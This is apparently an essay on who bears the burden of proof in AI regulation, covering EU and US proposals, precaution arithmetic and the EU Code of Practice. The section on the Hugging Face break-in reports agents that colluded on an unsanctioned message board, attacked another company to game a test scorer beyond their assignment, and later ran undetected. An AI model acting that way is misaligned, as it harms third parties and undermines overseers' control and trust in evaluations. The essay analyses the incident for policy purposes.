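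EU law puts more of the burden on the developer. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, the AI Act presumes that the model has the high-impact capabilities that bring it under the systemic-risk rules. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated". This works much like the race equality directive. The amount of computation is enough to require an explanation from the provider, even though it does not prove that the model is dangerous, just as the Ostrava figures did not prove that an official was prejudiced.

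After that, both providers and the Commission have something to prove. Laboratories that have signed the Code of Practice must justify their judgment that a model's risks are acceptable. But before the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, its own evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can act before an incident occurs, but a bare possibility of harm is not enough.

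### When nobody can rule a danger out

Developers' own policies have come closest to treating a possible risk as sufficient grounds for action. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the third level in a system that required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. The threshold for ASL-3 concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model crossed it, but concluded that it could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model crossed the threshold.

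Anthropic added filters to Opus 4 that blocked answers about biological weapons and tightened its security against theft of the model, partly because of a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring such a weapon. Those using Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, and those with only the internet scored 25 percent. The difference was large, but the trial was small and tested only written plans. Anthropic described its decision as precautionary and provisional.

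OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, in July 2025. The company treated the product as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The safeguards included a fast classifier that picked out conversations about biology and a reasoning model that then checked them for dangerous content.

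In both cases the developer had to show that the model lacked a dangerous ability. When it could not, it had to add safeguards but could still release the model. This fairly mild consequence made such a strict rule easier to accept. Each developer also judged its own evidence, and if either had decided that the evidence was good enough to rule out the danger, no outsider could have overturned that decision.

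Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026, according to Terms.Law's *Trump AI Policy Analysis 2026* (2026). Under the new policy, it still chose stricter safeguards when it had doubts about CB-1. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, but it seems to have weighed the evidence rather than ruled the ability out. A strict reading of the 2025 approach might have led to a different result. OpenAI's rule for doubtful cases may also change when it rewrites its Preparedness Framework.

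### Proving safety before release

Some reformers want the law to put the whole burden of proof on developers. *Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers of high-risk AI to show regulators that their systems keep risks below acceptable levels. Most countries already regulate medicines this way, and a company cannot sell a new drug until the regulator accepts its evidence. Support for the idea has grown inside the AI industry. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have argued that laboratories should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems.

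It is hard to prove from experience alone that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose a developer wanted to show this way that a model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If the chance is *p*, the probability of seeing no catastrophe in *n* independent years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95 percent confident that the chance is below *p*, the developer needs this probability to be at most 5 percent, which requires *n* to be about 3/*p*. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Even with 20 such models in use at once, it would take 1,500 years.

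A developer therefore has to argue from what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and a safety case is meant to make that argument. Some researchers propose that a second team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that the regulator hears both sides. Feakins and colleagues, the critics of AI safety cases, are also sceptical of risk cases, because authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected them.

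A government that had to prove danger would have the same trouble, because it cannot wait for a catastrophe to provide the evidence. So when the standard of proof is high, whichever side bears the burden will usually lose. In the bank's case, checking a few thousand more loan files might settle the question, and the burden matters only until that is done. With rare catastrophes, the evidence may never arrive, so deciding who bears the burden comes close to deciding whether developers may release powerful models at all.

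Much can also depend on what happens when an evaluation misses its deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a blueprint for federal AI rules that OpenAI published in June 2026. It points out that, under the blueprint, the government's evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead with the release if the test was late. Under drug law, a late decision keeps the product off the market. An AI developer that can release after a deadline has much less reason to help the evaluator finish on time.

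### Amodei's proposal and its critics

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for federal legislation in an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a pause but argues that developers need to slow down enough to build AI safely. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the law would:

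1. require a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or starts using one internally;
2. require testing by government agencies or organisations they license;
3. place outside evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee;
4. set a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next one;
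5. moderate the pace at which the whole industry's models advance.

The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", but only through a well-defined administrative process. Developers would thus have to produce the evidence, while the government would apparently still have to find the risk unacceptable. This is much stricter than the state laws, but it does not require developers to prove that their models are safe.

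David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. This worry is reasonable for details such as who writes the tests, but less convincing as an objection to the whole plan, because the rules would apply to frontier developers, including Anthropic, and not to smaller companies. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside the company. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but one of the academics Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

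Other critics doubt that Anthropic would accept a workable power to block models. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. To block a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster above California's size threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

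Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Commerce ordered Anthropic in June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, and that the company cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Amodei considered the government's cybersecurity concern vague. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that nobody had settled what evidence should trigger such an order.

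In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz answers that some mistakes with frontier AI would be permanent, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it in court afterwards. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, is closer to this view. It would let the Commerce Department suspend a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and a provisional order would need only a preliminary determination (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). According to PolicyRisk, provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, and final orders would generally last up to 90 days unless Commerce renewed them.

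Suppose three experts test a new model, and two of them conclude that it would help a novice make a biological weapon. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would probably refuse to block the model, because a two-to-one split hardly shows an imminent risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce might be able to issue a provisional order while it looked for better evidence. Under the 2025 company policies, the developer would add safeguards and release the model. If the developer had to prove safety, it would have to withhold the model until it could answer the two experts' concerns.

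Anthropic is right that officials can abuse an emergency power, and quick court review is a good remedy. But its draft put the burden of proof on Commerce, which knows far less about a frontier model than the developer does. In *Danfoss*, the Court of Justice moved the burden to the employer because only the employer could explain how it set pay. A law could similarly require Commerce to show reasonable grounds for concern, such as an independent evaluator's adverse report, and then require the developer to answer them.

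### Where the burden falls

A rights claimant who wants compensation generally has to show a loss, and *Osman* requires much more than a conceivable danger, whereas a laboratory starts assessing a risk because the harm is possible. The difference is smaller when someone wants to stop a system. A court can stop a rights violation without proof of injury because the interference is itself the wrong, and in the SyRI case the state admitted the interference. Catastrophe law has no equivalent to an interference, so officials who want to stop a model have to argue about the probability of the disaster.

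The table includes EU duties for high-risk systems that begin in December 2027.

| | Rights, under EU and human rights law | Catastrophic risk, under current law | Catastrophic risk, under the proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At release** | The provider must show that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements, often through its own checks. Certain deployers must complete a FRIA. | EU: developers that signed the Code must justify their judgment that the risk is acceptable. US states: developers must publish a framework but need not prove safety. | *Affirmative Safety*: the developer must prove safety. Amodei: the developer must submit to testing, and the government must find an unacceptable risk to block the model. |
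| **In use** | The deployer must keep its FRIA up to date, but the person affected often has to notice the harm. | The developer must report serious incidents and, in the EU, keep assessing the risk. | Amodei: the developer must also give embedded evaluators access. |
| **Before a regulator** | The deployer must be able to demonstrate that it complies with data protection law. | EU: the provider must rebut the presumption based on computation. The Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern to require mitigation. | FRONTIER Act: Commerce must make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. |
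| **In court** | The claimant must show an interference, or facts that suggest discrimination. The state or respondent must then justify or disprove it. | California: the state must prove that the developer broke the law, for example by violating its own framework. | Anthropic's October draft: Commerce must prove a foreseeable and imminent risk. |

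## Does a larger possible harm justify acting on weaker evidence?

Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, whoever bears the burden of proof. A regulator that demands near-certainty will let some dangerous systems through, but acting on every suspicion will block many harmless ones. Philosophers of science call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

In 1953, Richard Rudner made the classic argument that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on "how serious a mistake would be". Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis beyond all doubt, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. For example, a manufacturer should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

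Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could report a probability and let officials decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and thought that a scientist who announces a probability has accepted that the figure is right, which takes the same kind of judgment. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that the problem starts earlier, when scientists record their data. Pathologists had examined the same slides of rat livers three times to find out whether dioxin causes cancer, and had counted different numbers of tumours. They had to class a doubtful slide either as cancerous, which may overstate the danger, or as healthy, which may understate it. An expert who rates a frontier model's advice on chemical weapons has to make the same choice about a doubtful answer.

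### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple formula shows how the size of a harm affects the probability at which it makes sense to act. Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. Without any precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. A precaution costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the loss, so with the precaution the expected total is *C* + (1 − *r*)*pL*. It is worth taking if

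*C* + (1 − *r*)*pL* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

Suppose a frontier model might contribute to a disaster that would cost €1 trillion. Extra testing and safeguards would cost €50 million and halve the expected loss. They are worth the cost if the probability of disaster is above €50 million ÷ (0.5 × €1 trillion), or 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a benefits agency suspects a fault in its new fraud software. If the fault exists, claimants will lose €40 million in total. The agency could have its staff check every flag, which would cost €10 million and prevent half the loss. Its threshold is €10 million ÷ (0.5 × €40 million), or 1 in 2. The developer should therefore act at a probability 5,000 times lower than the agency should.

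The other two terms matter as much as the size of the harm, as two more invented precautions show:

| Precaution | Cost | Share of loss removed | Possible loss | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing of one frontier model | €50 million | 50% | €1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| A duty to report incidents | €5 million | 1% | €1 trillion | 1 in 2,000 |
| A long delay to all frontier models | €50 billion | 50% | €1 trillion | 1 in 10 |
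| Staff checks on every fraud flag | €10 million | 50% | €40 million | 1 in 2 |

So even a trillion-euro disaster doesn't justify every precaution. The probability of disaster must be a thousand times higher to justify the long delay than to justify the extra testing. The reporting duty is cheaper than the testing, but justifying it still takes a higher probability because it prevents so little.

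A low probability is also different from weak evidence. Astronomers have very good evidence that a large asteroid is unlikely to hit the Earth this year. Under the formula, a regulator should act at a lower probability when the possible harm is larger, but the regulator still needs a way to estimate that probability.

One approach is to average the different estimates of the risk, weighted by how confident the regulator is in each. Suppose a regulator is 90 percent confident that the chance of a disaster is 1 in a million, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 1,000, which is well above the threshold for extra testing, so being unsure doesn't justify doing nothing. However, almost all of that average comes from the pessimistic estimate, so anyone who persuades the regulator to give such an estimate 10 percent weight has largely decided the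 policy.

### Invented probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think regulators should not use such numbers at all. In AI as Normal Technology's 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use past cases, but nothing like human extinction from AI has happened. A physicist can use a theory to estimate the risk from asteroids without having seen a large impact, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third is personal judgment, but people's judgments differ enormously.

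Their main example is a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the forecasters' was 0.38 percent. The AI experts' 75th-percentile estimate was at least 100 times the forecasters' 25th-percentile estimate.

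We can't use past performance to decide which forecasters to trust about rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that that forecaster was worse. Someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers could therefore have an excellent record.

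These are strong reasons not to treat 3 percent as a measurement, but weaker reasons to ignore the danger, because doing nothing also depends on a view about the probability. A government that rejects the extra testing in the table because of its cost is acting as though the chance of disaster were below 1 in 10,000. Even the forecasters' median for extinction is 38 times that, although the tournament covered most of a century and a single model would account for only part of the risk. Both medians are too low, however, to justify a precaution that is worthwhile only if the probability is above 1 in 10.

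Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument that better forecasts would not fully answer. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so restrictions need a justification that inaction does not. This is a good argument against measures such as banning anyone from publishing a model because of one group's guess. It has less force against a duty to test, which takes away little freedom and could produce evidence that both sides would accept.

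### Pascal's mugging and extreme tails

The formula has a well-known weakness when possible losses have no upper limit. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version of the problem, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an astronomical reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. A campaigner could similarly justify any precaution by describing a bad enough disaster.

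Philosophers have suggested several solutions. We could cap how much any outcome counts, or become more sceptical as the promises get bigger, since the mugger can easily add a few zeros. We could also ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, but someone could evade that rule by dividing up a risk. If regulators ignored anything below 1 in 100,000, developers could release 1,000 models that each had a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing a disaster, and the combined chance would be about 1 in 200.

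Most arguments about AI risk don't depend on tiny probabilities. People who want more precaution generally think the chance of a catastrophe is at least a few in a thousand, and we buy insurance against less likely events. Their estimates may be wrong, but that is a different objection from the Pascalian one, that a tiny chance of enormous harm shouldn't dictate what we do.

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the worst cases can dominate an expected loss if their probability falls more slowly than their size grows. In the invented figures below, each loss is ten times the one above it. Each tenfold increase halves the probability if the tail is fat and divides it by 100 if the tail is thin.

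| Loss | Chance, fat tail | Expected loss | Chance, thin tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | 1 in 100 | €10 million | 1 in 100 | €10 million |
| €10 billion | 1 in 200 | €50 million | 1 in 10,000 | €1 million |
| €100 billion | 1 in 400 | €250 million | 1 in 1 million | €100,000 |
| €1 trillion | 1 in 800 | €1.25 billion | 1 in 100 million | €10,000 |

An analyst who looked only at the first row could not tell the two situations apart. Weitzman also argued that a lack of data can itself create a fat tail, because a few observations cannot rule out extremes. A lack of data can therefore be a reason to take more precautions.

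Weitzman's calculation produces an infinite expected loss in some cases. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that this requires people to be willing to pay almost anything to avoid a minute chance of extinction. They plainly aren't, given how little governments spend on the risk from asteroids. Weitzman accepted that the loss needs an upper limit, but the result then depends heavily on the limit the analyst picks. So the argument is a better reason to examine the worst cases than a guide to how much to spend on them.

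### Precautions carry risks too

The precautionary principle is the best-known legal response to this kind of uncertainty. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is modest because it rules out only one reason for waiting. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to do something new to prove that it is safe.

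The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that stronger versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing, because precautions create risks of their own. Testing a drug for longer before release protects patients from side effects, but patients it would have saved may die in the meantime. A strong version of the principle would forbid both releasing the drug and withholding it. People overlook this because they notice some dangers more easily than others. Sunstein does accept a narrower principle for potential catastrophes, as long as regulators also consider the downsides of the precautions.

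The formula can include these costs. If the €50 million testing programme also had a 1 in 100 chance of delaying a medical advance worth €10 billion, its expected cost would rise by €100 million, and the threshold would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. That is a small change, but drastic measures could have much larger side effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic interventions to stop superintelligent AI from escaping control could make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. They would rather reduce the uncertainty and make society more resilient to shocks from any source.

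Resilience is attractive because it helps even if the forecasts are wrong. Better defences against pandemics would save lives whether the next pathogen came from an animal or from someone using a chatbot. But resilience doesn't always remove the need for restrictions on AI, since some disasters might leave no opportunity to recover.

### Why rights lawyers reject the calculation

Suppose police hear that one of 1,000 biology graduates may be planning to start a pandemic that would cause €1 trillion of damage. Detaining all of them would cost €100 million and halve the expected loss. Under the formula, detaining them is justified if there is more than a 1 in 5,000 chance that the plot exists, although at least 999 of the detainees would be innocent. Counting each detainee's suffering as an additional cost of €1 million would raise the threshold only to about 1 in 450.

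A rights lawyer would object to doing this calculation at all, because each graduate is entitled to liberty unless the police have a reason to suspect that particular graduate. A benefit to everyone else, however large, is not such a reason. Philosophers such as Scanlon make the same objection to adding up harms across people.

The law limits which precautions a state may take, but it doesn't require the state to ignore small probabilities. Testing a model, filtering its answers or delaying its release mainly restricts a company's freedom to do business. States may limit that freedom for good reasons, and preventing mass death is among the strongest. Precautions that single out individuals for surveillance or detention are much harder to justify on the same evidence.

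The formula also gives the benefits agency too much freedom. At a 40 percent chance that the software has the fault, the staff checks would prevent an average loss of only €8 million and cost €10 million, so the agency could skip them and keep the money while the claimants suffered the loss. Rights law doesn't let the agency wait until a fault is more likely than not, because a state has to justify interfering with people's rights from the start, even when the total harm is fairly small.

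### Judging one person by the odds

Courts are reluctant to rule against someone because of statistics alone, even when the statistics are reliable. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a woman driving at night who swerves to avoid a weaving cab and crashes into a parked car. Red Cab runs 60 percent of the cabs in town and Green Cab runs the rest, so it is 60 percent likely that a Red Cab driver was responsible. Civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely than not, yet most people think it would be wrong to make Red Cab pay. They would feel differently if a reasonably reliable witness had seen a red cab.

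Thomson's explanation is that the witness's evidence is causally connected to the accident. The witness reports a red cab because a red cab was there, whereas Red Cab's share of the market has nothing to do with which cab made the woman swerve.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) offer a related test, sensitivity, in which they ask whether the evidence would probably have been different if the accusation were false. If a green cab had caused the crash, the witness would probably have reported a green cab, but Red Cab would still have had 60 percent of the market. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher think courts should care about sensitivity mainly because of incentives. If courts decided such cases by market share, Red Cab would pay for every unexplained accident and Green Cab for none, so neither would gain anything from driving more carefully.

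Fraud-detection software often produces this kind of evidence. It may flag a claimant because 60 percent of past claimants with similar records committed fraud, and it would also flag an honest claimant with the same record. Such a flag may justify reviewing the claimant's file, but not demanding money back. The Finnish tribunal objected to the credit company's scoring for a similar reason.

The European Court's use of statistics in the Roma schoolchildren case is consistent with this. Those figures were evidence about a school system, not about whether any one child had learning difficulties. They pass the sensitivity test because they would probably have looked different if the system had treated Roma children equally.

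Critics can reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical, since we trust witnesses only because they are usually right. A court that ignores good statistics will also make more mistakes overall. Enoch and colleagues can accept this, because they think some extra mistakes are worth it if the law gives people a reason to behave well.

The same test applies to evidence about frontier models. A model's score on a difficult virology exam is fairly sensitive, because a model without the ability would probably have scored lower. The amount of computation used in training is not sensitive, because it would be the same whether or not the model turned out to be dangerous. That is acceptable in the EU AI Act, which uses computation only to decide which providers have to explain themselves. Forecasts of extinction do worst, because the forecasters of 2022 would probably have given similar numbers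 even if AI were going to be safe.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Scientists and officials have argued about these questions since California considered SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote that the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". The seventeen signatories, who include Narayanan, warned that major laws could do more harm than good if legislators did not understand the risks. They wanted more research on marginal risk, more transparency from developers and an early-warning system. They also proposed a blueprint that would set out in advance which discoveries should lead to which policies, so that people who disagree about the future could still agree on how to respond to a particular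 discovery.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the evidence we have is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many receive industry funding. Unprecedented disasters leave no evidence beforehand. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

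They point out that tobacco and oil companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research. They also criticise Bommasani and colleagues for not disclosing that five of the signatories had ties to for-profit companies, including Meta. The group later added a note that several signatories had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

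People have also used the demand for evidence against rights-based rules. Casper and colleagues quote the policy adviser Jacob Helberg, who called such rules a solution to a problem that "really doesn't exist", arguing that there had been no massive evidence of AI discrimination. But the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had come to light years earlier. More evidence therefore doesn't always settle the matter, and rights advocates too have reason to be wary of a standard that opponents can keep raising.

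Casper and colleagues mainly propose separating substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which covers how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Weak evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15 as of February 2025, a national AI institute. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted some of the others.

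Casper and colleagues' position is much closer to Bommasani and colleagues' than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both groups want transparency and reporting now, and both accept that heavier rules need better evidence. The formula gives the same result, since the threshold for acting is low when a precaution imposes little burden. Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the downside of process rules practically negligible, because a reporting duty would still cost money even if nobody learned from it. But they are right that a regulator can't reasonably demand proof before asking companies for the information needed to provide it.

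Governments' scientific advisers have taken a similar position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, asks policymakers to generate evidence by setting up reporting by frontier developers.

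The harder disagreement is about expensive measures that might be needed before conclusive evidence arrives. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report doesn't say which mistake is worse, but it does distinguish between risks by the strength of their evidence. There is strong empirical evidence for risks from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while the case for some future risks rests on models, laboratory studies and theory. The 2026 edition concentrates on frontier risks and, unlike the first edition, doesn't cover bias or privacy, so someone who read only the 2026 edition would not see how much better the evidence often is for harms to rights.

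### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Fortune, 2026), people had often dismissed predictions of such events as hypothetical. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told the magazine that nobody had intended the attack, no human was in the loop, and it "caused real-world harm".

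Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible to complete honestly, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They went ahead even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

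The agents were trying to get a good score, and nothing in these findings suggests that they wanted to harm people or take power, as in the more dramatic scenarios. But this is less reassuring for a regulator concerned with catastrophic risk than it might seem, because the agents attacked another company's systems for the sake of a test result. An AI system evidently doesn't need a hostile goal to do something its developer would never have allowed.

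METR had incomplete records and relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that matters to its conclusions. These limits could change some of the numbers, but they are unlikely to change the basic finding that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that nobody had ordered.

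The break-in is therefore some observed evidence of loss-of-control risk, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that theoretical warnings are now coming true but concedes that the incidents so far have not caused significant damage. The agents' activity also died down when their runs ended, so this was not a loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense. However, Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that two later generations of agents carried on undetected for weeks.

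How much a regulator should change its mind depends on how surprising the incident would have been if the danger were small. Suppose the regulator had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. If the break-in was ten times as likely in a world heading for such a catastrophe as in one that isn't, the odds become 10 to 99, or about 9 percent. If it was only twice as likely, the probability rises to about 2 percent. A sceptic can reasonably choose the lower ratio, since every new technology has accidents. With either ratio, the probability stays below the 1 in 10 needed to justify the long delay, while the extra testing in the earlier table was already justified before the incident. The incident matters most for measures in between, such as one that is justified only if the probability is above 1 in 20.

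Some people have an interest in making the danger look large. Lawfare notes that warnings about the break-in also advertised how capable OpenAI's models are, and compares this to what the historian Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype", criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. Lawfare does not suggest that OpenAI staged the attack. OpenAI is also not the only source for the facts, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it five days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible.

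The public might have learned much less if there had been no outside victim. The technology newsletter Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to publish this much detail or to give METR access. A similar incident confined to one company's computers could easily remain secret, so regulators should be careful about concluding that such incidents are rare because few are known.

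## Why did the EU's code make some harms compulsory to assess and not others?

A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, in which AI distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful individuals. Discrimination is not one of the four, although when the drafters finished in July 2025, researchers had documented many cases of AI discrimination and none of an AI system permanently escaping human control.

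The drafters, independent experts the Commission had appointed, wanted evidence that a harm comes specifically from the abilities of the most capable models, and did not rank harms by how well documented they were. Their critics thought it should be enough that a harm was real and that a widely used model could spread it.

### From six compulsory risks to four

The first draft, which the European Commission published on 14 November 2024, required companies to assess six risks. Four were early versions of the final four, and the other two were the use of AI to automate AI research and "large-scale discrimination". The draft allowed but did not require companies to identify other risks, such as large-scale invasions of privacy. The drafters left open what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented to them.

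Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* merged automated AI research into loss of control and kept discrimination, as long as it was illegal and on a large scale. One of its examples was a model that passes its bias on to many products built on it. Companies now also had to consider privacy and both kinds of sexual image when they looked for further risks. The drafters explained that they had chosen the compulsory risks partly on practical grounds, including whether a model's developer could assess the risk and whether anyone had already shown how to assess at least part of it.

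In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed discrimination from the list of risks that companies had to assess. A company had to assess a risk outside the four compulsory ones only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Critics called these other risks optional. Strictly speaking, they were conditional, but the company itself would decide whether its model met the condition.

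The final version, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, kept the four compulsory risks in Appendix 1.4 and added a broader search for other risks. When a company lists the risks its model could pose, it must consider fundamental rights and draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include discrimination, privacy and both kinds of sexual image. The company then analyses these risks and decides which are systemic.

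| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compulsory risks** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Discrimination** | Compulsory | Compulsory if illegal and large-scale | Assess if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Consider, then assess if systemic |
| **Privacy** | Company may add it | Must consider | Same as discrimination | Same as discrimination |
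| **Sexual images without consent** | Open question | Must consider | Same as discrimination | Same as discrimination |

In *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the result as an attempt to "split the difference". Some of the critics were satisfied. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI welcomed the inclusion of fundamental rights. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told IAPP that the final text had important provisions on those rights (*European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

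The gain was smaller than it looks, because the final code kept the third draft's condition that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Appendix 1.2 lists this as the first of three essential characteristics, whereas growth with the number of people using the model is only a "contributing" characteristic. A company could therefore list discrimination as a possible risk, conclude that weaker models discriminate too, and assess only the four compulsory risks. The main improvement is that the company has to look for risks to rights before it dismisses them.

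### The drafters' reasons

The drafters based the four-item list on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs said the "core component" of that definition is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and they urged the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. They asked for this the day the final text came out, so adding fundamental rights to Appendix 1.1 had not changed their reading of the law.

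They also argued that other laws dealt better with the risks they had removed. According to the third draft, these laws included the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest technology companies.

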